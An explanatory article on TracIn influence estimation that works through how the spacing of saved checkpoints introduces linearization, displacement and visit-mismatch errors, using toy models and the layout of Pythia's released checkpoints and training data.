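# Checkpoint spacing and approximation error in TracIn-style influence estimates

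## What does a TracIn score measure, and why is it computed from saved checkpoints?

TracIn estimates how much one training example helped or hurt a machine-learning model on one other example. It is a method of training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. People use it to find mislabelled data and to explain odd predictions. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method; later papers usually cite this work under the first author's surname, Pruthi. TracIn remains a common baseline. For example, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests TracIn on tracing facts in fine-tuned language models.

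TracIn adds up small contributions along the training run. The full sum needs the model's weights at every step, which almost nobody has. Outsiders have only saved checkpoints, often thousands of steps apart, so they estimate the sum from those. The error this introduces depends on what the full sum measures.

### Training in brief

A neural network computes its outputs using a long list of numbers called weights. The loss measures how far the model's prediction on an example is from the right answer, so lower is better. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

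Each such move is called a training step, or iteration. The learning rate multiplies the gradient to set the size of the move. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into moves. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses only the gradient times the learning rate. Each step normally uses a minibatch, a small random group of training examples whose gradients the optimizer averages. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. For instance, Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes a training set of 1,000 examples in batches of 50, for which an epoch takes 20 steps.

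The learning rate usually changes during training. It climbs from a low value to its peak during warmup at the start, then falls during decay. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one training step. Some checkpoints also include the optimizer state (running averages that optimizers such as Adam keep between steps), but many do not. A checkpoint interval is the steps between two consecutive checkpoints.

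### From loss changes to gradient products

Suppose first that training uses one example per step. At step $t$ the optimizer takes example $z_t$ and moves the weights from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$. Someone who wants to explain the model's prediction on a test example $z'$ could measure the loss on $z'$ before and after every step. Garima and colleagues define the idealized influence of a training example $z$ as the total fall in that loss over the steps that used $z$:

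$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\big[\ell(w_t,z')-\ell(w_{t+1},z')\big]$$

If the score is positive, the loss on $z'$ fell on balance when the model trained on $z$, and $z$ is called a proponent of $z'$. If the score is negative, $z$ is called an opponent. Liu and Pruthi (2021), in *TracIn*, describe a model that parses requests to the Google Assistant. For the query "disable my alarm", the top opponent was "disable my timer", spoken while an alarm was active. They concluded that users often mix up the two words.

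TracInIdeal has a useful bookkeeping property. With $n$ training examples, initial weights $w_0$ and final weights $w_T$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{TracInIdeal}(z_i,z')=\ell(w_0,z')-\ell(w_T,z').$$

Each training step uses exactly one example, so summing the scores over all examples counts every step once. The loss on $z'$ after step $t$ is also the loss before step $t+1$, so the intermediate losses cancel, leaving only the initial loss minus the final loss. The scores therefore add up to the model's total improvement on $z'$ over the run.

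This clean division requires single-example batches and, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), an optimizer without momentum. Momentum carries earlier gradients into later steps, so although the terms would still cancel, part of the loss change at $z$'s step would be due to examples from earlier steps.

Real training usually violates both conditions. Batches can hold thousands of examples, and there is no obvious way to divide the observed change in loss among them. Dividing it equally would give helpful and harmful examples in the same batch the same score.

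A first-order approximation gets around the batch problem. Let $g_t(z)$ stand for the gradient of the loss on an example $z$ at the weights $w_t$, and $\Delta_t$ for the movement of the weights at step $t$. For a small step, the change in the test loss is close to its gradient times that movement:

$$\ell(w_t+\Delta_t,z')-\ell(w_t,z')=g_t(z')\cdot\Delta_t+O(\|\Delta_t\|^2)$$

Under SGD with one example per step, $\Delta_t=-\eta_t\,g_t(z_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Substituting this and dropping the last term gives

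$$\text{fall in the loss on }z'\text{ at step }t\;\approx\;\eta_t\,g_t(z_t)\cdot g_t(z').$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, which means a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the test loss.

A model with a single weight shows the size of the dropped term. Let the training loss be $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$ and the test loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, with the weight starting at $w=0$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The two gradients are −2 and −1, so the approximation predicts that the test loss will fall by 0.2. The weight moves to 0.2 and the test loss falls from 0.5 to 0.32, a drop of 0.18, so the prediction is off by 0.02. Halving the learning rate reduces this error to 0.005, because the dropped term grows with the square of the step.

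For a minibatch $B_t$ of $b$ examples, SGD moves the weights along the average of $b$ separate gradients, so the approximate loss change is a sum of $b$ separate terms. Each example gets its own term:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac1b\,\eta_t\,g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z')$$

This is TracIn proper, a dense sum using the weights at every step that involved $z$. The formula is specific to SGD because Adam updates the weights differently, which changes the product inside the sum.

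### What a dense sum would require

Evaluating the dense sum for a whole training set requires the weights at every step and the contents of every batch. One option is to compute the scores during training, when each $w_t$ is already in memory. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) does this, with a shortcut for the gradient products. However, the test example must be available before training starts, and people mostly want to explain predictions that a finished model has already made. Someone who downloads a released model can't use this method.

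The alternative to using selected checkpoints is to save a copy of the model at every training step. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru et al., 2026) uses Pythia, EleutherAI's family of openly released language models. The largest has 12 billion weights and was trained for 143,000 steps. At two bytes per weight, one copy of that model takes 24 gigabytes, and a copy from every step would take about 3.4 petabytes. The 154 checkpoints that EleutherAI released for it take less than 4 terabytes.

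Replay can also recover missing weights by restarting training from a saved checkpoint with the same data in the same order. Replaying a whole run takes about as much compute as training the model again, and Garima and colleagues call it "obviously impractical". In-run scoring would also need a replay from checkpoints if test data arrived after training. According to *Traceprop* (2026), the researchers behind the in-run method acknowledge this and expect the extra compute to reduce the method's advantage.

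Even if every weight vector were saved, scoring a new test example would require computing its gradient at every training step. For Pythia, that is 143,000 gradient computations per test example, compared with 154 using the released checkpoints.

Using checkpoints does not, however, reduce the work of computing training gradients. The dense sum needs an example's gradient only at the steps that used it, while the checkpoint version needs every example's gradient at every checkpoint. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the checkpoint version is generally slower in practice. Its advantages are that it needs less storage and can score test examples chosen after training.

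### The checkpoint version

Garima and colleagues call their practical version TracInCP, with CP for checkpoint. Given $k$ saved weight vectors $w_{t_1},\dots,w_{t_k}$, it is

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,g_{t_i}(z)\cdot g_{t_i}(z').$$

A toy model with two weights and two checkpoints shows the arithmetic. Take one test example and two training examples, A and B:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | TracInCP |
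| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.05 | |
| Test gradient | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | |
| Gradient of A | (3, −1) | (1, −1) | |
| Contribution of A | 0.1 × (6 − 1) = 0.5 | 0.05 × (1 − 2) = −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Gradient of B | (−1, 1) | (−2, −1) | |
| Contribution of B | 0.1 × (−2 + 1) = −0.1 | 0.05 × (−2 − 2) = −0.2 | −0.3 |

The scores make A a proponent of the test example and B an opponent. However, A's contribution changes sign between the checkpoints, so A would be a weak opponent if the score used only the second checkpoint.

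The derivation of TracInCP from the dense sum rests on these assumptions:

- Between two consecutive checkpoints, training visits each example exactly once.
- The step size stays constant between checkpoints, and $\eta_i$ is its value between checkpoints $i-1$ and $i$.
- The first checkpoint after a visit supplies the weights for that visit, in place of the unsaved weights at which it took place.

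Garima and colleagues need the first assumption only to keep an approximate version of the sum lemma, and they consider the score useful without it. In practice people often ignore it. They themselves used only every thirtieth checkpoint in one image experiment, with all checkpoints at epoch boundaries. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026), which runs TracInCP as a comparison method, has one setting with checkpoints at epochs 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Training visits each example four times per interval there, and the formula counts one visit. That miscount is fairly harmless, since it scales all scores alike and leaves their order intact. (The same goes for the factor $1/b$, which TracInCP leaves out.)

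Another setting in the same work has checkpoints half an epoch apart. About half of the examples then go unused in each interval, but the formula still adds a product for them. In the toy model, if training used A only once, just before checkpoint 1, A's true contribution was close to 0.5. If training used A only once, just before checkpoint 2, it was close to −0.05. TracInCP gives 0.45 in both cases.

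Using the checkpoint after the visit is a convention. Nishida and colleagues use the one before it in a related measure built from Pythia's checkpoints. Neither is better in general, because the weights are very close to the earlier checkpoint's if training uses the example right after that checkpoint, and close to the later checkpoint's if training uses it at the end of the interval.

TracInCP can also be read as a sum of hypothetical loss reductions rather than as an approximation to the dense sum. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these from actual reductions. TracInIdeal adds up the reductions that took place, while TracInCP adds up those that would have followed, to first order, if the optimizer had taken a step on $z$ at each checkpoint, where the real step probably used something else. Garima and colleagues offer the same reading, which allows them to score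 examples that were never in the training set.

On this reading, the coarse sum has an advantage because TracInCP gives two identical copies of an example the same score. The copies will usually land in different batches, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report that their idealized scores can differ by several orders of magnitude. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore regard TracInCP as closer to expected influence, an average over the random orders in which training might have gone through the data.

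*Data Shapley in One Training Run* takes the opposite view, warning that checkpoint scores may deviate significantly from TracInIdeal and depend heavily on the choice of checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also cautions that using only selected checkpoints may hurt accuracy. Which view is right depends on the question. The dense sum is the target for someone asking what a particular document did in the one run that produced a released model, so any departure from it is error. But if the question is what such a document tends to do, part of the departure is the removal of noise.

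To measure the departure, researchers score the same pairs of examples both ways and correlate the results. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to the ranks of the numbers, so only their order counts. Neither is sensitive to overall scale, so a coarse sum that was exactly ten times too large for every pair would still get a 1 on both.

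## What errors enter when a few checkpoints stand in for the whole run?

The simplest case is an example $z$ that training uses once, at step $t$, under SGD with one example per step. Let $D_t$ be the fall in the loss on the test example $z'$ at that step, which is also the TracInIdeal score of $z$. Let $p_t=g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z')$ be the gradient product at step $t$, and let $c$ be the checkpoint that stands in for that step. If the learning rate $\eta$ is constant (real schedules add an error of their own), the TracInCP score is $\eta\sum_i p_i$, with one product per checkpoint. Its error splits exactly into three parts:

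$$\eta\sum_i p_i-D_t=\underbrace{(\eta p_t-D_t)}_{\text{linearization}}+\underbrace{\eta\,(p_c-p_t)}_{\text{displacement}}+\underbrace{\eta\sum_{i\neq c}p_i}_{\text{visit mismatch}}$$

Linearization error comes from treating the test loss as linear over a step. Displacement error arises because the score uses gradients at the checkpoint's weights rather than at the weights where the visit to $z$ took place. Visit mismatch is the sum of the products from checkpoints whose intervals contain no visit to $z$.

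Saving more checkpoints shrinks the displacement error, because the nearest checkpoint is closer to the visit. It doesn't reduce the linearization error, which a dense sum also has. It usually increases the visit mismatch, because each new checkpoint adds another product.

The split measures error against $D_t$, the loss change at the step itself. Training on an example also alters every later step, and Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that TracIn has no term for this later effect, however many checkpoints it uses.

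### Linearization within one step

During a step the weights move along a straight segment, and the slope of the test loss can change along it. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026), a study of how an optimizer's history affects forgetting, expresses the exact loss change as the integral of the slope along that segment. The integral equals the first-order term plus a remainder due to curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. For a short step $\Delta$ the remainder is close to $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss. TracIn drops this term, which grows with the square of the learning rate.

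The approximation works well for single steps. Garima and colleagues compared predicted and actual loss changes on 100 test images, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.978. In language-model training, *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports correlations close to 1 after the initial rapid drop in loss slows.

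The experiment in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* measured the size of the error instead. The researchers took trial steps on random subsets of a batch, using a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights. After they discarded outliers, the first-order prediction was generally within 5% of the actual loss change at a learning rate of 0.001, and within 10% at 0.0001. (In theory the smaller rate should give the smaller relative error. The researchers blame numerical error and division by very small loss changes.)

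Errors of this size can still add up over a run. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) divided the changes in a network's training loss among its individual weights, for nine combinations of small image classifiers and optimizer settings. The first-order changes, summed over all steps, overstated the total fall in the loss every time, by between 75% and about 4,250%. The errors did not cancel because the loss tends to curve upwards along the path, so the slope at the start of a step predicts too large a fall. When they instead used a weighted average of the slopes at the start, middle and end of each step, subdividing further where necessary, the total error dropped below 0.3%.

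A 4,250% error is compatible with a correlation of 0.978 because the error is in the net fall in loss, while the correlation is measured across individual steps. Training raises the loss at some steps and lowers it at others, and the net fall can be small compared with the total rises or falls. Suppose the falls add up to 100 and the rises to 98, for a net fall of 2. If the approximation overstates the falls by 2%, the estimated net fall is 4, twice the true value, while the step-by-step correlation barely changes.

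This makes even a dense TracIn score a doubtful measure of how much an example changed the loss, since the scores of all examples together may far exceed the actual drop in loss. Rankings are probably less affected, because the overstatement applies to all examples to some degree. Lan and colleagues used small networks with constant learning rates, so their percentages may not hold for language models.

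### Gradients at the wrong weights

Displacement error depends on how much the gradient product changes between the checkpoint and the visit. A bound on this change needs two constants. Let $G$ be an upper limit on the length of either gradient. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the gradients, which means that moving the weights by some distance changes a gradient by at most $L$ times that distance. Adding and subtracting $g_t(z)\cdot g_c(z')$ gives

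$$p_t-p_c=g_t(z)\cdot\big[g_t(z')-g_c(z')\big]+\big[g_t(z)-g_c(z)\big]\cdot g_c(z').$$

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. In each of the two terms, one factor is a gradient, with length at most $G$, and the other is a change in a gradient, with length at most $L\|w_t-w_c\|$. Therefore

$$|p_t-p_c|\le 2GL\,\|w_t-w_c\|.$$

The training gradient and the test gradient can each change by up to $L$ times the distance between the two weight vectors. Each change affects the dot product in proportion to the length of the other gradient, which is at most $G$. The bound has a factor of 2 because both gradients change. The error in the score is at most this bound times the learning rate, divided by the batch size if the score's formula includes that division.

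The bound depends on the distance between the weight vectors, not the number of steps between them. Weights that jitter back and forth for a thousand steps may end up close to where they started, so using a checkpoint from the start of that stretch would add little error, while a few dozen large steps in one direction can add much more. This fits the results of Nishida and colleagues, who replayed parts of a small Pythia model's training and found that their checkpoint approximation was much more accurate late in the run, when the weights moved less between checkpoints.

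The same constants allow a rough comparison with the linearization error. One SGD step moves the weights by at most $\eta G$, so $n$ steps move them by at most $n\eta G$. The displacement error in the score is then at most $2n\eta^2G^2L$, while the linearization error is at most $\tfrac12\eta^2G^2L$. The first bound is $4n$ times the second, or 2,000 times for a visit 500 steps away from its checkpoint. Both bounds assume the worst case, and the actual errors could have quite a different ratio, but a gap this large is a reason to worry more about checkpoint spacing.

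The displacement bound identifies what makes the error grow but gives little indication of its size, so plugging in numbers is unlikely to produce a useful forecast. A similar problem arises in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same kind of constants to derive a limit for a different method, one that estimates the effect of retraining without an example. That limit has a term that grows with the cube of the number of training steps. For a run of 143,000 steps, like Pythia's, the numerical factor in that term is about $6\times10^{15}$. Tan and colleagues argue that normalization layers and shortcut connections make modern networks fairly smooth, but concede that the limit may lose its practical relevance if the constants are very large, though the method itself would not necessarily fail.

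### The coarse sum as numerical integration

The bound covers one visit, but displacement errors can cancel or accumulate over many visits. Treating the sums as numerical integration helps show which happens. On a plot of the gradient product against the training step, the dense sum is the area under the curve (up to the learning rate), and a coarse sum estimates that area from the curve's height at a few points.

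The options have standard counterparts:

- **Checkpoint before the visit:** a rectangle over each interval, with the height of the curve at the interval's start.
- **Checkpoint after the visit:** a rectangle with the height at the interval's end.
- **Trapezoid:** the average of the two rectangles, which amounts to joining the two heights with a straight line.

A model with one weight $w$ shows how they perform. Let the loss be $\tfrac12hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, and let training run for 1,000 steps on 1,000 identical copies of one example, using each copy once. The test example is also identical. The gradient is $hw$, so each step multiplies the weight by $1-\eta h$. With $\eta h=0.001$ that factor is 0.999, and the gradient product shrinks by a factor of $0.999^2$, or about 0.998, per step. Choose the units so that the first product is 1, and leave out the common factor $\eta$. The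 dense sum is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{999}0.999^{2t}=\frac{1-0.999^{2000}}{1-0.999^{2}}\approx 433.$$

For the coarse sums, multiply each checkpoint's product by the number of steps in its interval:

| Checkpoint spacing | Before the visit | After the visit | Trapezoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 135 | 568 |
| 500 steps | 684 | 251 | 468 |
| 100 steps | 477 | 390 | 434 |

With a single interval, the rectangle estimate that uses the checkpoint before the visits is more than twice the dense sum, and the one that uses the checkpoint after them is less than a third of it. The trapezoid estimate, which averages the two, is 31% too high. Halving the spacing from 1,000 to 500 steps cuts the rectangle estimates' errors roughly in half and the trapezoid estimate's error to about a quarter. At a spacing of 100 steps, the rectangle estimates are still about 10% off, but the trapezoid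 estimate is nearly exact.

Linearization adds little error here. The dense sum is 432.6, and the actual fall in the loss, in the same units, is 432.4. The displacement bound is fairly tight in this model. It limits the change in the gradient product between the first and last weights to 1.26, and the actual change is 0.86.

When the checkpoints are evenly spaced, all three rules give every interior checkpoint the same weight, so the trapezoid rule's advantage over the whole run comes entirely from how it weights the first and last checkpoints. The before rule gives full weight to the first and none to the last, the after rule does the reverse, and the trapezoid rule gives half weight to each. In a sum over a long run, this can be a small correction.

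The choice of rule matters much more for one example that training visited once. The natural counterpart of the trapezoid is to interpolate between the two neighbouring checkpoints according to when the visit happened. Suppose the only checkpoints are at steps 0 and 1,000, and the visit was at step 900. The true product is 0.165, the two checkpoints give 1 and 0.135, and interpolation gives 0.222, which is far better than the earlier checkpoint but slightly worse than the later one. Interpolation also requires twice as many gradient computations and the step at which the visit happened.

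A checkpoint after the visit also introduces error because its weights already include what the model learned from the example. For a two-class classifier with the usual logistic loss, the length of an example's gradient is proportional to $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives the example's label. If the visit and the steps after it raise $q$ from 0.1 to 0.7, this factor falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and, with all else equal, the example's score on any test example shrinks about threefold.

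The distortion is worst for self-influence, a training example's influence score on itself, which Garima and colleagues use to find mislabelled data. The factor enters twice, so the score falls by a factor of nine. In pretraining, a single visit should usually matter less because each Pythia batch contains 1,024 sequences, but a near-duplicate elsewhere in the interval can have the same effect. Using the checkpoint before the visit avoids the example's own effect but also misses what the model learned from other data in between.

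Evaluating the test loss at two checkpoints gives the exact total change between them, whatever path the weights took, but not how much each example contributed. This total can be used to check coarse scores. Under SGD, the scores of all the examples in an interval, each divided by the batch size, should add up to roughly the measured fall in the loss. A random sample of the examples is enough to estimate the sum. In the one-weight model with a single interval, the check would immediately show that the 1,000 and the 135 are wrong. Scores can pass the check and still be wrong for individual examples, because the errors can cancel.

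### Why noisy training is harder

The one-weight model makes interpolation look more accurate than it would be in minibatch training. Its gradient product falls smoothly from start to finish, so every value inside an interval lies between the values at the two ends, and a straight line can't be far off. Minibatch training is much less smooth. Lan and colleagues found that in one of their image classifiers, trained with SGD for 5,000 steps, the average weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps and its gradient changed sign every 9.5 steps. At that rate, a gradient would change sign about 105 times between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, and one could infer almost nothing about the values in between from those at the two ends.

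On such a path, checkpoints behave more like random samples than like points on a curve. Suppose the gradient product has a mean of 1 over a stretch of training and a standard deviation of 3, and varies independently from one checkpoint to the next. The average of ten checkpoints then has a typical error of $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95, which is nearly as large as the mean being estimated. Halving this error takes forty checkpoints. The trapezoid rule doesn't reduce this sampling error, because its advantage depends on neighbouring values being related.

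The counts from Lan and colleagues are for single weights and don't directly measure how noisy gradient products are in practice. A dot product sums terms from millions of weights, so some of the jitter should average out. Real training probably lies between the two pictures, with fast noise on top of a slow trend, and interpolation can follow only the trend.

### Visits that never happened

A sum over checkpoints can integrate the curve perfectly and still misestimate the influence of an individual example. Language-model pretraining often makes only one pass over the data, so a given document contributes to one step, but an all-checkpoint score adds the document's gradient product at every checkpoint. With Pythia's 154 checkpoints, at least 153 of the 154 products for such a document correspond to training steps that did not use it.

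The alternative is an own-interval score, which keeps only the product from the interval that contains the visit:

$$\text{own-interval}=\eta\,p_c,\qquad \text{all-checkpoint}=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i.$$

Nishida and colleagues take the own-interval approach for their related measure. For each interval, they score only the sequences the model trained on during that interval. This requires knowing the order of the training data. If the developer has not released that order, only the all-checkpoint score is possible.

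The 1,000 identical copies show how far apart the two scores can be. With checkpoints every 100 steps, using the one before each visit, the copy from step 550 has these scores and errors (again without the factor $\eta$):

| | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Actual fall in the loss | 0.3325 |
| Linearization error | 0.0002 |
| Displacement error | 0.0350 |
| Own-interval score | 0.3677 |
| Visit mismatch | 4.4010 |
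| All-checkpoint score | 4.7687 |

Much of the mismatch comes from scale, and dividing the all-checkpoint score by the ten checkpoints reduces it to 0.48. The rest arises because every copy gets the same all-checkpoint score, while the true contributions fall from 1 for the first copy to 0.135 for the last. Own-interval scores follow that decline in ten steps, from 1 to 0.165.

Adding checkpoints would not make the own-interval and all-checkpoint scores converge. With a checkpoint at every step, the own-interval score becomes the dense TracIn score, while the all-checkpoint score, divided by the number of checkpoints, becomes the average of what the example would have scored at each step.

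Garima and colleagues defend that average in a footnote, calling the checkpoint version "an improvement on the idealized definition" in one sense, because it ignores the order in which a particular run visited the data. An illustration from Guu and colleagues shows the effect of order. Suppose two redundant examples each halve the test loss whenever training uses them, and the loss starts at 100. Whichever comes first lowers it by 50, and the other lowers it by 25. TracInIdeal therefore gives the first example twice the credit of the second, only because of the shuffle. Averaging over both orders gives each 37.5.

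However, this defence is incomplete, because an all-checkpoint score averages over possible visit times within one run rather than over reshuffled runs. Reshuffling the data would also change the weights. If the example were visited later, the checkpoints between the original visit and the new one would no longer include the effect of the original visit.

Another defence is to read the products as hypothetical training steps. Visit mismatch is then not an error, because the score does not describe real visits. Garima and colleagues caution, though, that text from outside the training set had no effect on the training process or the checkpoints. On this reading, a high score shows only that training on the document would have helped.

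The own-interval score is in principle the better estimate of what a document did in the actual run, since it has no visit mismatch. But it is noisier, because it depends on one pair of gradients at weights that may be hundreds of steps from the visit, while the all-checkpoint score averages over many checkpoints. The own-interval score also favours data from stretches of training when gradients were large, as with the early copies in the one-weight model. This is correct as an account of the run, but it can mislead anyone who takes the ranking to show which documents are most useful.

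## How far apart are Pythia's released checkpoints?

Most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, describe a suite of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile from which they had removed near-duplicates. Every model has 154 checkpoints on the same schedule:

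| Part of the run | Checkpoints | Steps per interval | Sequences per interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps 0 to 512 | 11 (steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, …, 512) | 1 to 256 | 1,024 to 262,144 |
| Steps 512 to 1,000 | 1 more (step 1,000) | 488 | 499,712 |
| Steps 1,000 to 143,000 | 142 more (every 1,000 steps) | 1,000 | 1,024,000 |

Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a 1,000-step interval covers about 1.02 million sequences and 2.1 billion tokens. A coarse sum must use the weights from one or both ends of the interval for all of them.

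Every Pythia checkpoint except the last is the starting point of one training step, so the release contains the exact starting weights for only 153 of the 143,000 steps, or about one in 935. For a sequence used at a random point in a 1,000-step interval between checkpoints, the earlier checkpoint is about 500 steps away on average, and the nearer of the two is about 250 steps away.

The first 11 checkpoints cover 0.4% of the run. A plain average over all 154 would give those 11 checkpoints 7% of the weight, twenty times their share of the steps. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister et al., 2024) measured how strongly Pythia models memorize their training data, and left out the ten log-spaced checkpoints to keep the measurements evenly spaced. A TracIn score could instead include them and weight each checkpoint by the length of its interval.

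The doubling pattern stops at step 512, and the next checkpoint is at step 1,000. That 488-step interval is nearly as long as all the training before it. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) reports that warmup lasts 1,430 steps, so the learning rate is still rising during this interval.

### Matching sequences to intervals

Own-interval scores can be computed for Pythia because Biderman and colleagues released the tokenized data and a script that rebuilds the batch used at every step. A sequence's position in the data order determines its interval. For example, the fifty-millionth sequence is in batch 48,829, because 50,000,000 divided by the batch size of 1,024 is 48,828.1. The model had taken 48,828 steps when it reached that batch, so the sequence belongs to the interval from step 48,000 to step 49,000, and the earlier checkpoint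 is 828 steps out of date.

Scoring every training sequence in an interval would still take about a million gradients. For their main analysis, Nishida and colleagues sampled 1,000 sequences per interval, about 0.1% of each interval's data.

The unit in this lookup is a sequence, which is often not a single document. Lesci and colleagues explain that a sequence can contain several documents with no marker between them, and that the model can use text from one document when predicting the next. A document's gradient in training therefore depended partly on its neighbours. Computing the gradient of the document alone changes the training example and adds an error that closer checkpoints would not fix.

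Biderman and colleagues count 334 billion tokens in the Pile. The standard Pythia models were trained on only 300 billion of them, so about a tenth of the Pile falls in no checkpoint interval. A document in that tenth has an own-interval score of zero, but its all-checkpoint score could still be large.

The deduplicated models have the opposite problem because their data holds only 207 billion tokens. A run of 300 billion tokens goes through it about one and a half times, so nearly half of the documents appear twice. An own-interval score for such a document should add a product from each of the two intervals. However, Lesci and colleagues note that the second pass contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences. A document may be next to different documents the second time, or be split in a different place, so finding its second occurrence requires searching for the text,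 and the two occurrences need separate training gradients.

The start of the second pass is also slightly unclear. Lesci and colleagues treat step 95,000 as the end of the first pass, but 207 billion tokens at 2.1 million per step would last until about step 98,700. For sequences between these two steps, checking the rebuilt batches is safer than relying on either figure.

Several faults in the release can also put the wrong weights or the wrong data into a score:

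- The file for step 116,000 of the 1-billion-weight model is wrong. Wang and colleagues concluded that it comes from a different run, partly because the weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are close to each other. A sum for this model should skip the file.
- Lesci and colleagues excluded the 2.8-billion-weight model because they found a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the data order. If they are right, its own-interval scores would use the wrong sequences.
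- EleutherAI also released models with 14 and 31 million weights. According to Pythia Paths, an unsigned note on the release, their standard repositories held models trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026. Anyone with an older download should check which data it goes with.
- An earlier version of the suite, known as v0, is still online. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card explains that three of its sizes used batches of 4 million tokens and that it had no checkpoints before step 1,000. Pythia Paths adds that the step labels for those three sizes are doubled, so "step 1000" means 500 actual steps.

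### How far the weights move

The displacement bound depends on the distance between checkpoints, and work on file compression provides a measure of that distance. *ULPack* (Srinivasan Ashok, 2026) losslessly stores each checkpoint as its difference from an earlier one. It orders all the values that the number format can represent and records how many places each weight has moved along that list. Larger moves take more bits to record. The compression ratio is the size of the compressed difference divided by the size of the full checkpoint, so a lower ratio generally means that the weights moved less.

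Srinivasan Ashok compressed all 143 differences between successive checkpoints 1,000 steps apart for the smallest model in Pythia's main suite, which has 70 million weights. The ratio of compressed to original size fell from 0.835 to 0.516 over the training run. Pythia's files use 16 bits per weight, so the compressed size fell from 13.4 bits per weight to 8.3. Each bit corresponds to roughly a doubling of the change relative to the size of the weight, so the typical relative change shrank by a factor of about 30.

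The model with 1.4 billion weights shows what happens between the early checkpoints:

| Checkpoints compared | Steps apart | Compression ratio | Bits per weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 16 and 32 | 16 | 0.314 | 5.0 |
| 256 and 512 | 256 | 0.639 | 10.2 |
| 512 and 1,000 | 488 | 0.724 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.788 | 12.6 |
| 100,000 and 101,000 | 1,000 | 0.562 | 9.0 |

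The weights barely move between the first few checkpoints, where the learning rate is close to zero. Compared with the 1,000 steps after step 100,000, their relative movement is more than twice as large from step 256 to 512 and about twelve times as large from step 1,000 to 2,000. Pythia's checkpoints are therefore closest together where the weights hardly move, and they reach their widest spacing while the weights are still moving fast.

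Model size makes less difference. Between steps 100,000 and 101,000, the ratio is 0.601 for the 70-million-weight model and 0.547 for the 12-billion-weight model. The relative change is about 1.8 times as large in the smaller model.

Srinivasan Ashok also varied the spacing. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, at seven points in the run, each doubling of the spacing between 1,000 and 10,000 steps added 0.42 to 0.55 bits per weight. If the weights moved in a straight line at constant speed, doubling the steps would double the distance, which adds a full bit. In a random walk, where each move is independent of the last, distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a doubling adds half a bit. The measurements are close to the random walk, so checkpoints 10,000 steps apart are only about three times as far from each other as checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

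Wang and colleagues' measurements also rule out a straight path. They compared the direction each weight of the 70-million-weight model had moved over the previous 1,000 steps with the direction of its net movement over the next 5,000. In the large weight matrices, which make up most of the model, the two directions soon agreed less than half the time, so a weight was slightly more likely to reverse direction than to keep it. Biases and normalization weights kept their direction more often.

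This makes wide spacing less harmful than it looks from the step counts, but it also means that closer spacing helps less. If distance still grows with the square root of the number of steps below 1,000 steps, halving the interval would reduce the distance by only about 30%, and halving the distance would take four times as many checkpoints. This is an extrapolation, because the release has no checkpoints inside these intervals. The pattern may also differ between models. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, Srinivasan Ashok's figures imply that going from 5,000 to 10,000 steps added about 0.7 bits.

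This is only indirect evidence about gradient error. A compression ratio averages over all the weights equally, but the gradient products may depend mostly on a small share of them. It also measures movement relative to each weight's size, so a tiny weight crossing zero counts as a large move even if the model's output hardly changes. Most importantly, it doesn't measure curvature (the constant $L$ in the displacement bound), and a short move in a sharply curved direction can change a gradient more than a long move in a flat one. The thirtyfold fall in relative movement would mean an equal fall in displacement error only if everything else in the bound stayed the same, and there is no reason to expect that.

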